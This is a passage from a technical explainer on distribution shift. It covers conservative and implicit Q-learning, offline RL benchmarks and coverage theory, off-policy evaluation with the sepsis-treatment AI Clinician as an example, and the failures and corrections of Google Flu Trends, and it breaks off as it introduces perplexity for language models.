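Here a_log is the action in the log, the sum runs over all actions in state s, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The ordinary squared error pulls the value of the logged action towards the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so minimizing it lowers the highest values. The term −Q(s, a_log) raises the value of the logged action again.

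Suppose there are only two doses, and a model assigns a value of 5 to the logged dose of 10 units and 8 to the unlogged dose of 40 units. The logarithm is then about 8.05. Its downward pull on each value is proportional to exp Q, so 95% of it falls on the 40-unit dose and 5% on the 10-unit dose. The penalty also pulls the logged dose upward, so overall it lowers the value of 40 units and raises that of 10 units, each with strength 0.95α. Once the value of 40 units has dropped to 2, it receives less than 5% of the downward pull, and the penalty has little further effect. Throughout, the squared error keeps the value of 10 units near its target, but no data counteract the penalty on the value of 40 units.

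A related version of the penalty makes the effect easier to calculate. It lowers each action in proportion to its probability π(a|s) under the learned policy and raises it in proportion to its probability b(a|s) under the behaviour policy. If a table can store a separate value for each pair of state and action, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

Q(s, a) = target − α · (π(a|s)/b(a|s) − 1)

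If doctors chose treatment A 90% of the time and B 10%, and the learned policy chooses each half the time, an update lowers B's estimated value by 4α and raises A's by 0.44α. The average value under the learned policy falls by 1.78α. The reduction equals α · Σ (π − b)²/b, where π is the learned policy's probability of choosing each treatment and b is the doctors'. This is never negative, so the update can't raise the average. Kumar and colleagues use this property to prove that the estimated value of the learned policy is a lower bound on its true value, if α is large enough to outweigh sampling error. With more data, a smaller α is enough. Individual values may still be too high, as A's might be here.

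The proof assumes that every action has nonzero probability in the log, so it covers rare actions better than missing ones. For missing actions, the ratio π/b is infinite and the outcome depends on how the network generalizes.

The formula also implies that CQL is likely to be too cautious when the behaviour policy rarely took the best action. Each update lowers the estimated value of a policy that always takes the best action by α if the behaviour policy took that action half the time, but by 9α if it did so a tenth of the time. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on logs that mixed expert and random behaviour, and CQL's performance fell as the random share rose. CQL would be even more cautious without the term that raises the values of logged actions. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* warns that a simpler penalty, which only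 lowers values, tends to underestimate them too much.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that this version of CQL finds the policy that maximises return in an environment built from the log, minus a penalty for differing from the behaviour policy. Lowering values is therefore closely related to restricting the policy, even though it doesn't require an explicit limit on the policy.

### Implicit Q-learning

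CQL still computes values for actions that nobody took, if only to lower them. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine avoid this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) by training on the values of logged actions alone. But averaging those values would only give the value of the behaviour policy, so to improve on that policy the method must estimate the value of the best logged actions.

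Implicit Q-learning (IQL) approximates this with an expectile, a kind of lopsided average. It trains a second network, V(s), to minimize

|τ − 1(u < 0)| · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The expression 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the mean value of the logged actions, but at τ = 0.9, actions valued above V(s) count nine times as much as those valued below it. If half the logged doses in a state have a value of 0 and half have a value of 10, the mean is 5 and the 0.9 expectile is 9. As τ approaches 1, V(s) approaches the value of the best logged action.

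IQL then trains Q towards r + γV(s') with an ordinary squared error, which averages out the luck in what follows each action. The expectile then reflects only differences between actions. Taking the expectile of these targets directly would favour actions that happened to be followed by good luck.

The policy is trained by behaviour cloning, with each logged action weighted by exp(k(Q − V)), where k is a constant. At k = 3, an action whose Q is 1 higher than V gets about twenty times the weight of one whose Q equals V. An action absent from the log gets no weight, however good it might have been.

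As τ approaches 1, IQL in theory approaches the best policy that the log supports, but V also becomes harder to fit. Kostrikov and colleagues used a τ of 0.9 for maze tasks and 0.7 for simulated walking and running. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) tested other choices for IQL and found five, including a higher τ and a different learning rate, that each reduced its total score by 14% to 17%.

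### Benchmark results from 2020 to 2026

For several years, most comparisons used D4RL, a 2020 collection of logs from simulated robots. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Caution prevented some severe failures on these tasks. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a standard online method (soft actor-critic) scored 0.8 when trained on a log from a moderately good hopping robot, while the cautious method CQL scored 58.0. On a mixture of random and expert hopping, CQL scored 110.5 and the best of the other methods scored 11.1.

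CQL's advantage over simple imitation is less certain. Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL beat behaviour cloning on all three logs of a robot arm in a kitchen, with a total score of 144.6 against 115.1. A year later, Kostrikov and colleagues listed the same total for CQL but a higher one, 154.5, for behaviour cloning, so CQL's apparent advantage depended on how well behaviour cloning had been run.

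These are the average D4RL scores that follow from the totals in Kostrikov and colleagues, as of 2021:

| Logs | Cloning | Cloning the best 10% of runs | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine walking and running logs | 51.9 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 76.9 |
| Six mazes with a four-legged robot | 16.7 | 22.4 | 50.6 | 63.0 |

On the walking and running logs, copying only the best runs did almost as well as the value-based methods CQL and IQL. The logs for the larger mazes contain few or no good complete runs, so the agent has to join useful parts of different runs. Copying can't do this reliably, and the value-based methods did much better there.

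By 2026 the standard D4RL tasks no longer separated good methods well. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes them as saturated since 2024 and uses OGBench, a generally harder set of simulated movement and manipulation tasks. Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) compared methods on 50 OGBench tasks in *ReBRAC-v2*. Behaviour cloning averaged 2.8 out of 100, IQL 23.4, the next-best method 52.3 and their own method 74.8. On D4RL's mazes, IQL averaged 57.2 and their method 90.2. They did not include CQL.

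ReBRAC-v2 restricts the policy but does not lower the values of unfamiliar actions in its training targets. It combines this older idea with a more flexible policy network, four value networks and a training schedule that begins with pure imitation. The form of the restriction mattered. When Tarasov and Katzschmann removed the terms that pull the policy's sampled actions directly towards logged ones, its average score on six tasks fell from 63.7 to 7.4. Retuning the remaining term, which rewards giving logged actions a high probability, raised the average only to 18.7.

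The researchers tried about 600 configurations on six of the OGBench tasks and chose settings by running policies in the simulator. On 40 other tasks that weren't used to choose settings, the new method still led by 74.1 to 54.2, so overfitting to those six can't explain most of its advantage. But a hospital couldn't choose settings this way, because it would have to test about 600 policies on patients.

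Progress was also uneven. ReBRAC-v2 averaged only 8.3 on the tasks in which a robot arm moves two cubes, while the best method averaged 40.1. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) lists scores of 27, 1, 0 and 0 for IQL on four of these tasks, and 97, 76, 73 and 30 for a newer method called Value Flows. IQL's strong results of 2021 are therefore a poor guide to how well offline methods can perform now.

### What the log has to cover

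Theoretical guarantees usually require a coverage condition. Let d_π(s, a) be how often the learned policy reaches a pair of state and action, and d_log(s, a) how often the log contains it. The condition is that some finite number C satisfies

d_π(s, a)/d_log(s, a) ≤ C for every pair

C is the largest ratio between how frequently the learned policy reaches a state-action pair and how frequently that pair appears in the log. If a non-negative error averages e over the log, it averages at most C · e over the pairs that the policy reaches. If C is 20, an average error of 0.01 in the log could become 0.2 in use. C is infinite if the policy reaches a pair that the log lacks.

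C can also become very large in long tasks. Suppose the logged policy chooses at random between two actions at each step, the learned policy follows one fixed sequence, and the state records all the choices so far. After 20 steps, the learned policy always reaches a state that the logged policy reaches about once in a million runs.

Most guarantees also require a condition on the model family. Besides containing the true value function, the family often has to be able to represent the result of applying an update to any of its members. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) asked in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* whether weaker conditions would be enough.

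They described each pair of state and action by d numerical features and assumed that the value function of every policy is a linear function of them. They also assumed that the logged data vary equally in all d directions, which is the best possible coverage of the features. For a task with one step, these conditions make ordinary linear regression accurate with a moderate amount of data. But for H steps, they proved that any algorithm needs on the order of

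(d/2)ᴴ

samples, in some environment, to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. With ten features, the formula gives about 10 million for ten steps and about 95 trillion for twenty.

A log can cover every feature direction without containing the states that a policy reaches, so a linear model has to extrapolate to those states. Its small errors then enter the targets for the previous step, where extrapolation can enlarge them again. If each step doubled the error, twenty steps would multiply it by about a million. Sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so offsetting this growth would take about a trillion times as much data.

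Pessimism doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues show that a standard regression method gives unbiased estimates in their example, but with exponentially large variance. They also extend the result to finding a good policy. In this version, the agent first chooses between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard environment, so it can't choose well without knowing what the hard environment is worth.

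The theorem describes the worst case, so not every long task is necessarily this hard. It does not rule out efficient learning when the learned policy stays close enough to the logged behavior, or when the model family satisfies stronger conditions. The hard environment has only two actions and a number of states roughly proportional to d · H, so a log that covered all its state–action pairs well would also remove the difficulty.

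### Where performance is lost

Much of the work on offline learning has tried to improve value estimates. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found that the bigger obstacles are often turning the value function into a policy and getting that policy to behave well in states it meets only once it is in use. They recommend training the value function on diverse data and having the policy make fuller use of it than IQL's weighted cloning does, for example by combining behaviour cloning with training the policy to choose high-value actions.

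A deployed policy may enter unfamiliar states, which is a different kind of distribution shift from extrapolation error. The training targets use next states from the log, so the value network never evaluates an unfamiliar state during training. Making the values more pessimistic does not train the policy to handle such states.

Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) later removed much of this shift to see what difficulty remained. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, they used four hard OGBench tasks with up to a billion transitions each, a thousand times the usual amount. They left out goals that might require generalization beyond the data and checked that the same data-collecting programs were good enough for easier versions of the tasks. None of four standard methods, including IQL, solved all the tasks. All four failed completely when a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes, and enlarging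 one method's networks to 591 million parameters did not fix this.

Park and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the length of the tasks. They tested this on a simulated combination lock, where the right choice moves the agent one state forward and a wrong one sends it back to the start. As the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 states, Q-learning with ordinary one-step targets got worse faster than a version whose targets summed the rewards over 64 steps. With the longer targets, errors pass through one sixty-fourth as many updates. The log in this experiment covered the relevant choices, so poor performance by an offline policy is not by itself evidence of distribution shift.

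The 2024 and 2025 results are compatible, because the later study used more expressive policies and a hundred times as much data, which eased the earlier bottlenecks. However, *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by training on fixed-length segments can make good and bad policies indistinguishable, even with unlimited data.

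### When training continues online

A developer may train a first policy on the log and then let it learn from its own actions. This supplies evidence missing from the log, but the new transitions come from a different distribution, so the value network has to evaluate unfamiliar states and actions while the policy is already using its estimates. CQL can also push the values of the old actions far below their true returns. A mediocre new action with a realistic value may then look better than a good old one, and the policy may temporarily lose what it learned from the log.

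Kostrikov and colleagues followed offline training with a million steps of online training. On the six D4RL mazes, IQL's total score rose from 370.1 to 473.7 and CQL's from 151.5 to 231.1. CQL improved from 31.1 to 99.4 on one small maze but fell from 23.0 to 0.0 on a medium one. CQL's score also fell from 31.2 to 9.9 on a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen.

This is some evidence that the method of offline training affects later online training, but the comparison may have been unfair to CQL. It began online training on the medium maze with a score of 23.0, although it scored 61.2 on that maze in the same paper's offline comparison. The scores before and after a million steps also do not show whether a policy got worse before it recovered, which could matter greatly outside a simulator.

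Language models can have a similar mismatch. A model trained on fixed transcripts learns to predict each next token (a word or part of a word) from text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues text that it has partly written itself. This training is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, so mistakes can compound too.

On-policy distillation, which resembles DAgger, reduces the mismatch between training and use by training a smaller model on its own answers. The smaller model writes an answer, a larger model gives its own probabilities for each next token in that answer, and training moves the smaller model's probabilities towards them. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues found that this outperformed training on fixed answers in summarization, translation and arithmetic. The developers of Qwen3, a family of language models released in 2025,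 first distilled an 8-billion-parameter model from fixed answers. They reported that on-policy distillation then raised its score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 74.4%, though some of that gain may have come from the additional training rather than from reducing the mismatch. The method also needs a larger model that gives good guidance after the smaller model makes mistakes.

### Judging a policy before anyone uses it

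If trying a policy is dangerous, the developer has to estimate its performance from the log of another policy. Importance-weighted evaluation multiplies the total reward of each logged run by

w = π(a₀|s₀)/b(a₀|s₀) · π(a₁|s₁)/b(a₁|s₁) · …

and averages the results. The probabilities of moving from one state to the next cancel, because they are the same under both policies. If the behaviour probabilities are known and cover every action the learned policy might take, the estimate is correct on average and needs no model of the environment.

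But the product varies enormously over long runs. Suppose doctors choose between two treatments with equal probability and the learned policy chooses one of them 80% of the time. The average squared weight for one step is 0.8²/0.5 + 0.2²/0.5 = 1.36, and over T independent steps it is 1.36ᵀ. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives an approximate effective sample size. Ten thousand runs of ten steps have an effective sample size of about 460, but a million runs of fifty steps have one of less than 1. Wang and colleagues note that methods which avoid this exponential growth need substantial assumptions about the value function or the model.

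The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018, shows the difficulty. It recommended doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers sorted records from US intensive-care units into 750 patient states and 25 dose combinations at four-hour intervals, and rewarded survival. They then used importance weighting on records from other hospitals to estimate the learned policy's value. The estimate was higher than for the doctors' decisions, and mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the policy's recommendations.

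The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the recommendations does not show that those doses caused survival. Doctors may have departed from the recommendations because a patient was sicker in ways the records did not capture. Gottesman and colleagues raised this problem of hidden causes in 2019 guidelines that Komorowski co-wrote, and warned that the effective sample may be much smaller than the number of patients. For example, if a doctor had an even chance of matching the recommended dose at each of 18 four-hour steps, only one patient in about 262,000 would match throughout. Jeter and colleagues examined the recommendations for individual patients in 2019 and questioned whether the system had learned optimal treatment. The 2018 study used only past records, so no patient in it received a dose on the system's advice.

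Testing is also a problem in industrial control. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* described real deployments of reinforcement learning in this field as rare in 2025. It tested policies on a simulated chemical reactor, where those trained with behaviour cloning and IQL sometimes settled away from the desired operating point. Adding a layer that corrected their actions improved control.

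However, Zhan and colleagues reported in 2021 that four coal-fired power plants in China had deployed DeepThermal, which learned to control combustion from past operating data. It combined those data with filtered examples from a learned simulator and limited how far the policy could explore in the simulator. The developers also reported better combustion efficiency in experiments at real plants. Plant operators can measure the effect of a new policy soon after they try it, whereas the outcome that matters in sepsis may take weeks to appear and a bad trial can kill a patient.

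## Why did search queries stop tracking the flu?

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, had much faster feedback than a system that recommends sepsis treatment. It used Google searches to estimate what share of Americans' visits to the doctor were for flu symptoms, and the official figure for each week came out one or two weeks later. An estimate of a current quantity made before the official figure is out is called a nowcast. Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic and later overestimated the flu for most of two years, even though anyone could compare its estimates with the official figures.

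Those figures come from ILINet, a network of practices and clinics that report to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. They give the percentage of visits each week that are for influenza-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. They don't count infections, so they leave out people with flu who stay at home and include some patients who have a different virus.

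### From 50 million queries to one number

Google's engineers chose the queries without using medical knowledge. They started with the 50 million most common search queries in the United States between 2003 and 2008 and calculated each query's share of all searches by week and region. They tested every query on its own as a predictor of the CDC's percentage in nine regions, each time fitting on three quarters of the weeks and checking the correlation on the rest. They ranked the queries by average correlation and added them together from the top of the list. They kept the first 45, whose sum gave the best fit on held-out data.

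The final model had a single input, Q, the share of all searches that were for one of these 45 queries. It estimated I, the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness, from

logit(I) = α · logit(Q) + error, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p))

For small shares, logit(p) is close to ln p, so the model converts a relative change in searches into a relative change in estimated visits. If α were 1, a doubling of flu searches would roughly double the estimate, whatever caused the extra searches.

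The engineers fitted α on 1,152 data points, 128 weeks from each of the nine regions, and obtained an average correlation of 0.90 with the official figures. For the final test, they used 42 more weeks, from March 2007 to May 2008, that they had kept out of every earlier step, and obtained a correlation of 0.97.

The test was careful by the usual standards, but the held-out season was another ordinary winter, in which people used much the same search engine in much the same way as before. The test therefore couldn't show how the model would perform if those conditions changed. Its 378 data points, from nine regions over 42 weeks, were also not independent, because the flu rises and falls across the whole country and each week resembles the last. The test supplied only about one new observation of whether searching keeps the same relation to illness from one year to the next.

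The engineers also trained Flu Trends only on weeks in the flu season, because the CDC published no figures for the rest of the year. Flu Trends still produced estimates for the summer, although its training data contained no examples of flu in warm weather.

The engineers warned that during a pandemic, worried but healthy people might search for flu and push the estimates too high, but when a pandemic came a few months later, the estimates were too low instead.

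### The first wave of 2009

A new strain of H1N1 influenza reached the United States in the spring of 2009. That September, Google replaced the original model with one fitted to data from the first months of the pandemic as well as the earlier seasons. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) compared the two. In the first wave, from the end of March to the beginning of August, the original model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.29 with the official figures, compared with 0.95 for the updated model's.

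The second number measures fit rather than prediction, because the updated model's training data included that wave. The second wave is a better test, though the training data included its first six weeks. In that wave, the typical error (root mean square) was 0.7 percentage points for the updated model and 2.3 for the original.

Cook and colleagues also left out the weeks of 27 April and 3 May because of the enormous media attention to the new virus. This makes sense for a study of how ordinary searching relates to illness, but it means the correlations exclude two weeks when health officials needed good estimates more than in most others.

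The failure had a lot to do with the queries the original model used. Searches for complications of flu, such as "pnumonia" (a common misspelling), made up 42% of its search volume, and searches for the symptoms of complications another 6%. During the pandemic, people made fewer of these searches relative to doctor visits than in earlier years. To check this, Cook and colleagues built models from single queries. The one based on "symptoms of flu" still followed the official figures closely, while those based on "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below them. Over the whole pandemic period, the original model's estimates were too low by an average of 1.4 percentage points.

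Searches for flu symptoms made up 69% of the volume in the updated model, compared with 8% in the original. The mix of searches within this new set of about 160 queries kept changing. The share for specific symptoms such as fever fell from 39% before the pandemic to 28% in the first wave and 20% in the second, while the share for flu symptoms in general rose to 38% in the second wave. These changes partly cancelled out, which may be why the total still tracked the flu well.

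Some of the apparent error may have come from the official figures. Cook and colleagues cite evidence that people with fairly mild illness were more willing to see a doctor in the first weeks of the pandemic. This would raise the percentage of visits for flu symptoms even if no more people were ill, and searches would not necessarily rise too. A change in how people searched or in when they saw a doctor would be concept shift, but nobody has worked out how much of the error came from each.

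### When a high correlation hides a large error

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, compared ten seasons of Flu Trends estimates with official data. For each epidemic, they estimated how far visits for flu symptoms rose above the seasonal baseline and added up the excess, then did the same for Flu Trends. In the table, a ratio of 1 would mean that the two totals agreed. R² is the square of the correlation.

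| Epidemic in the United States | Official peak | Flu Trends peak | Ratio of excess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Autumn 2009, updated model | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| Winter 2012–13, updated model | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 | 0.90 |

In the spring of 2009, the original model registered only 3% of the excess, even though its estimates correlated closely with the official data (R² = 0.91). Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall together, so it would be the same if every estimate were a tenth as large. In New York City, where the first wave was worse than any other epidemic of the decade, the estimates rose by only about 0.05 percentage points for each one-point rise in the official data.

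An R² of 0.91 is hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.29 in Cook and colleagues, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.08. The difference probably comes from the two weeks of heavy media coverage, which Olson and colleagues included. If searches and visits both jumped in those weeks, those two points could produce most of the correlation. Both studies found that the original model underestimated the pandemic.

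Olson and colleagues also calculated R² separately for the years used to fit each model and the years of live use. Nationally, it fell from 0.91 to 0.64 for the original model and from 0.94 to 0.73 for the updated one. For New York, the original model's R² fell from 0.89 to 0.03.

### Two years of overestimates

The updated model did well in the autumn of 2009 and reasonably well in the season after the pandemic. Then its estimates became too high, exceeding the official figures in 100 of the 108 weeks between 21 August 2011 and 1 September 2013. In the 2011–12 season they were at times more than 50% too high, and in the following winter they reached more than double the official level.

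A nowcast is useful only if it improves on what people could work out without it, such as by projecting the flu forward from published CDC figures. In a comparison from this period, Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.486 percentage points, while a model that used only earlier CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311. Even projections from three-week-old CDC figures were more accurate than Flu Trends. But a model that combined Flu Trends with the CDC figures had an error of 0.232, about a quarter lower than with the CDC figures alone, so the searches still contained useful information about the flu even though the estimates made from them were badly off.

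Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, argue that such comparisons were unfair to Flu Trends. Because clinics often report late, the CDC revises its figures for weeks or even months. Most earlier studies had given the CDC-based models the final figures, which nobody had at the time. Using an archive of the figures as first published, Kandula and Shaman found that, excluding the 2012–13 season, the mean squared error of Flu Trends was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures. This is a milder verdict, but Flu Trends still did worse in every season they examined. In 2012–13 its mean squared error was 5.85, compared with 0.18 for the CDC's first figures.

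### Overfitting, alarm or a changed search engine?

With 50 million candidate queries and 1,152 data points, some queries will match the flu by luck. How well they can match depends on how many of the data points are independent. If all 1,152 were independent, the best of 50 million queries unrelated to flu would reach a correlation of only about 0.16. With twenty independent points, it would reach about 0.9. The flu data were probably closer to the second case, since they covered four winters and anything that rises every winter will fit them fairly well. "High school basketball" was among the 100 best queries, although it didn't make the final 45.

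The selection procedure is documented, but Google never published the full list of queries, so the presence of accidental winter queries in the final model is an inference. Such queries would help explain the error in 2009, because a model that partly detects winter will miss flu in the spring even if people search just as they did before. This failure would combine a loss of support with a shortcut, much like that of a classifier that relies on grass to recognise dogs. Accidental winter queries are a poor explanation for the later errors. The updated model's training data included a warm-weather epidemic, and overfitting doesn't explain why its estimates were too high in nearly every week for two years.

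Media alarm is another possible explanation. If news reports lead healthy people to search for flu symptoms, the same amount of illness produces more searches, which is a temporary concept shift. The timing of the worst error fits. Flu Trends peaked in mid-January 2013, three weeks after the official figures did, and New York declared a public health emergency on 12 January. But alarm over one severe season cannot explain why estimates had been too high since August 2011, through a mild winter and two summers.

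Some critics also argued that the updated model had already performed well during scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Google had fitted the model to data from both periods.

The remaining explanation is that Google changed the search engine. The company reported in June 2011 that it had begun suggesting related searches, and in February 2012 that it had begun showing possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as fever or cough. Someone who typed "flu" might now see a suggested search for flu treatments and click on it. That would add a flu-related search without any additional illness, and a model with a fixed α would raise its estimate of flu. This too is concept shift, but it lasts until somebody refits the model. Google, which supplies the data, causes the shift by changing its product for commercial reasons. Its search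 blog listed 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone.

The changes are documented, but their effect on Flu Trends is inferred. The main evidence is that searches for flu treatments and for how to tell flu from a cold closely tracked the model's errors. The new features would have encouraged these searches. However, people alarmed about flu might make the same searches, and no outside researcher could turn the suggestions off and compare the results.

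Habits may also have changed gradually. Heumann and Steinhubl (2025), in *Associations Between Online Search Trends and Outpatient Visits for Common Medical Symptoms*, estimate that US searches for "cough" grew by 208% between 2004 and 2019, while population-adjusted visits to a doctor for a cough fell by 41.5%. Searches per visit therefore rose about fivefold, or roughly 12% a year. If flu searches had drifted at the same steady rate, a model fitted in 2009 would have been about 40% too high three years later, even without any effect from alarm or search suggestions.

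This calculation is rough because the search counts are reconstructed from relative popularity. Part of the survey of visits also stopped publishing data after 2011, so the fall in visits may be overstated. A smooth drift also fits poorly with the 2010–11 season, when Flu Trends slightly underestimated the flu in the Mid-Atlantic region. Changes to the search engine seem to best explain why the bias began fairly suddenly and lasted two years, and media alarm may have added to the peak of January 2013. But nobody has measured either effect separately.

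### Using last week's error

The estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, but those weeks can't be counted as 100 separate failures because the errors were autocorrelated, so the error in one week helped to predict the error in the next. The size and direction of the errors also varied with the time of year. The usual error bars assume independent errors and would therefore be too narrow. These patterns also make the errors partly correctable.

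Suppose each week's error is ρ times the previous week's error plus a new random part. An analyst who subtracts ρ times last week's error is left with only the random part, whose variance is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the original error. If ρ is 0.9, 19% of the variance remains. If the latest known error is two weeks old, about 34% remains. If the errors were independent, ρ would be zero and last week's error would not help.

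Martin, Xu and Yasui (2014), in *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*, used a correction simple enough to do by hand:

estimate = last week's official figure × (1 + c × relative change in Flu Trends since last week)

Suppose that last week's official figure was 4% and Flu Trends rose from 8% to 10%, an increase of a quarter. With c = 0.65, the value fitted to data from 2010 to 2013, the new estimate is 4% × (1 + 0.65 × 0.25) = 4.65%. Flu Trends was twice as high as it should have been, but this doesn't affect the estimate, because an error that multiplies both weeks' figures by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

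Over those three seasons, the sum of squared errors fell from 177.4 for the original estimates to 12.1 for the corrected ones. Repeating last week's official figure would have given 17.0, so most of the improvement came from the official data and a smaller part from the searches. In 2012–13, the original estimates peaked 74% too high and three weeks late, while the corrected ones peaked 2% too low and one week late. Martin and colleagues also fitted c using only data from before that season and got 0.66, so the correction could have been made at the time. Google did not release its own recalibrated model until more than nine months after the peak.

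The correction depends on a relation that can itself shift. After Google's recalibration, a refit on data from the 2013–14 season gave c = 1.1 instead of 0.65. The old value still worked tolerably well, with a sum of squared errors of 2.1 compared with 1.6 for the new one.

Kandula and Shaman later tried a more flexible correction. Each week they refitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on recent official figures and recent Flu Trends estimates. Outside the 2012–13 season, this cut the mean squared error of Flu Trends by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215, compared with 0.301 for a forecast from official figures alone. In 2012–13 the correction reduced the error from 5.753 to 0.617, but the forecast from official figures alone did better, with an error of 0.431.

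Kandula and Shaman also describe the corrected estimates as more accurate than the CDC's first figures. Their tables don't seem to support this, since those figures had a mean squared error of 0.143 over a slightly longer period. The advantage of the searches is that they give an estimate about a week sooner.

### Models that refit every week

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014 and closed the service in 2015, without giving a reason. The last version was not clearly better than the earlier ones. By then, other researchers were building models that allow for changes in the relation between searches and flu. The best known is ARGO (autoregression with Google search data), which Shihao Yang and colleagues introduced in 2015. It combines past official figures with many separate search queries and refits all the weights every week using roughly the last two years of data. A penalty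 on the weights sets most of them to zero, so a query that stops being useful can drop out.

Even with refitting, the model adapts slowly. If the meaning of a query changes overnight, only a quarter of a two-year training window reflects the new meaning six months later. A shorter window adapts faster but leaves fewer weeks of data to estimate each weight. The official figures in the model limit the error, provided that they keep arriving.

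The search data that Google supplies has also kept changing. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, cite Myburgh's 2022 finding that Google changed the sampling behind its health data interface that January. Reported search volumes were higher afterwards, so researchers cannot directly compare them with earlier ones. Google also reports a zero when a query is too rare to pass a privacy threshold. When Djorno and colleagues downloaded data for 161 flu terms across 52 locations on 11 February 2024, 64% of the values were zeros, and when they downloaded data for the same terms and locations two weeks later, 84% were. A change in people's searches is very unlikely to explain the increase, because only two weeks had passed and most of each download covered earlier years. A model fitted to one download may therefore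 receive different inputs for the same past weeks from the next.

To fix this, they clean the data before any model uses it. They group queries that rise and fall together and ask Google for the combined volume, which is more likely to pass the threshold. In Tennessee, for example, the data for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were 96%, 63% and 86% zeros separately, but only 40% zeros when combined. They then smooth the series using only past values and remove long-term trends.

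To test this, Djorno and colleagues forecast weekly hospital admissions for flu from October 2022 to April 2024. They started from a standard model that used only past admissions. Adding the raw search data raised its mean squared error by 54% nationally and by 22% across the states, even though they refitted the model every week. Adding the cleaned data lowered the error by 58% nationally and by 24% across the states. Grouping the queries produced most of the national gain.

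The national result is based on only 80 weeks, and two significance tests gave different results (p = 0.37 and p = 0.044). The state results look much stronger, with p below 0.00001, but that test assumes that 4,080 forecast errors are independent, when errors in neighbouring weeks and states are often similar. The researchers also used different cut-offs to select queries from the raw and cleaned data, so the comparison between the two is imperfect. Still, the study gives good reason to doubt that weekly refitting is enough when the inputs are noisy and unstable.

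### Searches compared with symptoms

Most of these studies check searches against doctor visits or hospital admissions, which depend on people's willingness to seek care. A survey in England allowed a more direct comparison because its 111,752 participants reported their symptoms at regular intervals from November 2023 to March 2024, whether or not they had seen a doctor. *Evaluating Google Trends as a proxy for symptom incidence* (Asplin, Fyles and colleagues, 2025) used the survey to estimate how many people developed each symptom per day, and compared the growth rate with that of Google searches.

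The correlation between searches and new cases varied widely by symptom. With the two series shifted to line up as well as possible, it was 0.81 for sore throat but only 0.25 for shortness of breath. Searches for shortness of breath rose through most of the winter, while new cases did not. The correlation also varied by age. For fever, it was highest among 3-to-17-year-olds, whose parents may well have done much of the searching.

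Searches generally came after symptoms, by about 3 days for fever, 5 for cough and 12 for shortness of breath, which may be because people wait a few days before they look something up. But the lag could partly be an artefact. Asplin and colleagues had to estimate how long symptoms last in order to calculate the number of new cases from the number of people with a symptom. Their estimate for fever was at least 9 days, when 1 to 5 is usual. Overestimating the duration places the start of the illness too early. The study covers a single winter, so it can't show whether the relation between searches and symptoms is stable from year to year.

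Research on COVID-19 gives more reason to expect instability. Several studies found that searches for loss of smell rose one to three weeks before reported cases. Others found that these searches rose at the same time or later, especially once news coverage had made the symptom well known. Velichko and Mahmoud (2026), in *Asymmetric Bidirectional Predictive Dynamics in Google Search and COVID-19 Time Series*, tested whether adding search data improved forecasts based only on past values, over horizons of up to 14 days. Searches for "loss of smell" reduced the typical error in forecasts of reported cases by about 10% on average. Searches for "covid test" made forecasts of the share of positive tests slightly worse on the same measure.

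Chatbots may now be changing what people type into a search engine. Heumann and Steinhubl cite a 2024 survey in which 17% of adults said they used AI chatbots at least once a month to find health information, and they expect these tools to keep changing how people look for it. A model with fixed weights would underestimate the flu if people asked a chatbot instead of Google about their symptoms, but could overestimate it if the chatbot's answers sent them to Google for more detail. The survey did not measure whether people who use chatbots search less, and any effect on flu nowcasts is still conjecture.

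## How much worse do language models predict text written after their training?

Flu Trends relied on a fixed relation between illness and the words people typed into a search engine. Language models, which assign a probability to each word that could come next in a text, depend more broadly on how people use words. Developers train them on text written before some date, and people then use them on text written later.

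The standard measure of how well such a model predicts a text is perplexity. For a text of N words w₁, w₂, …,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln p(wᵢ | earlier words))

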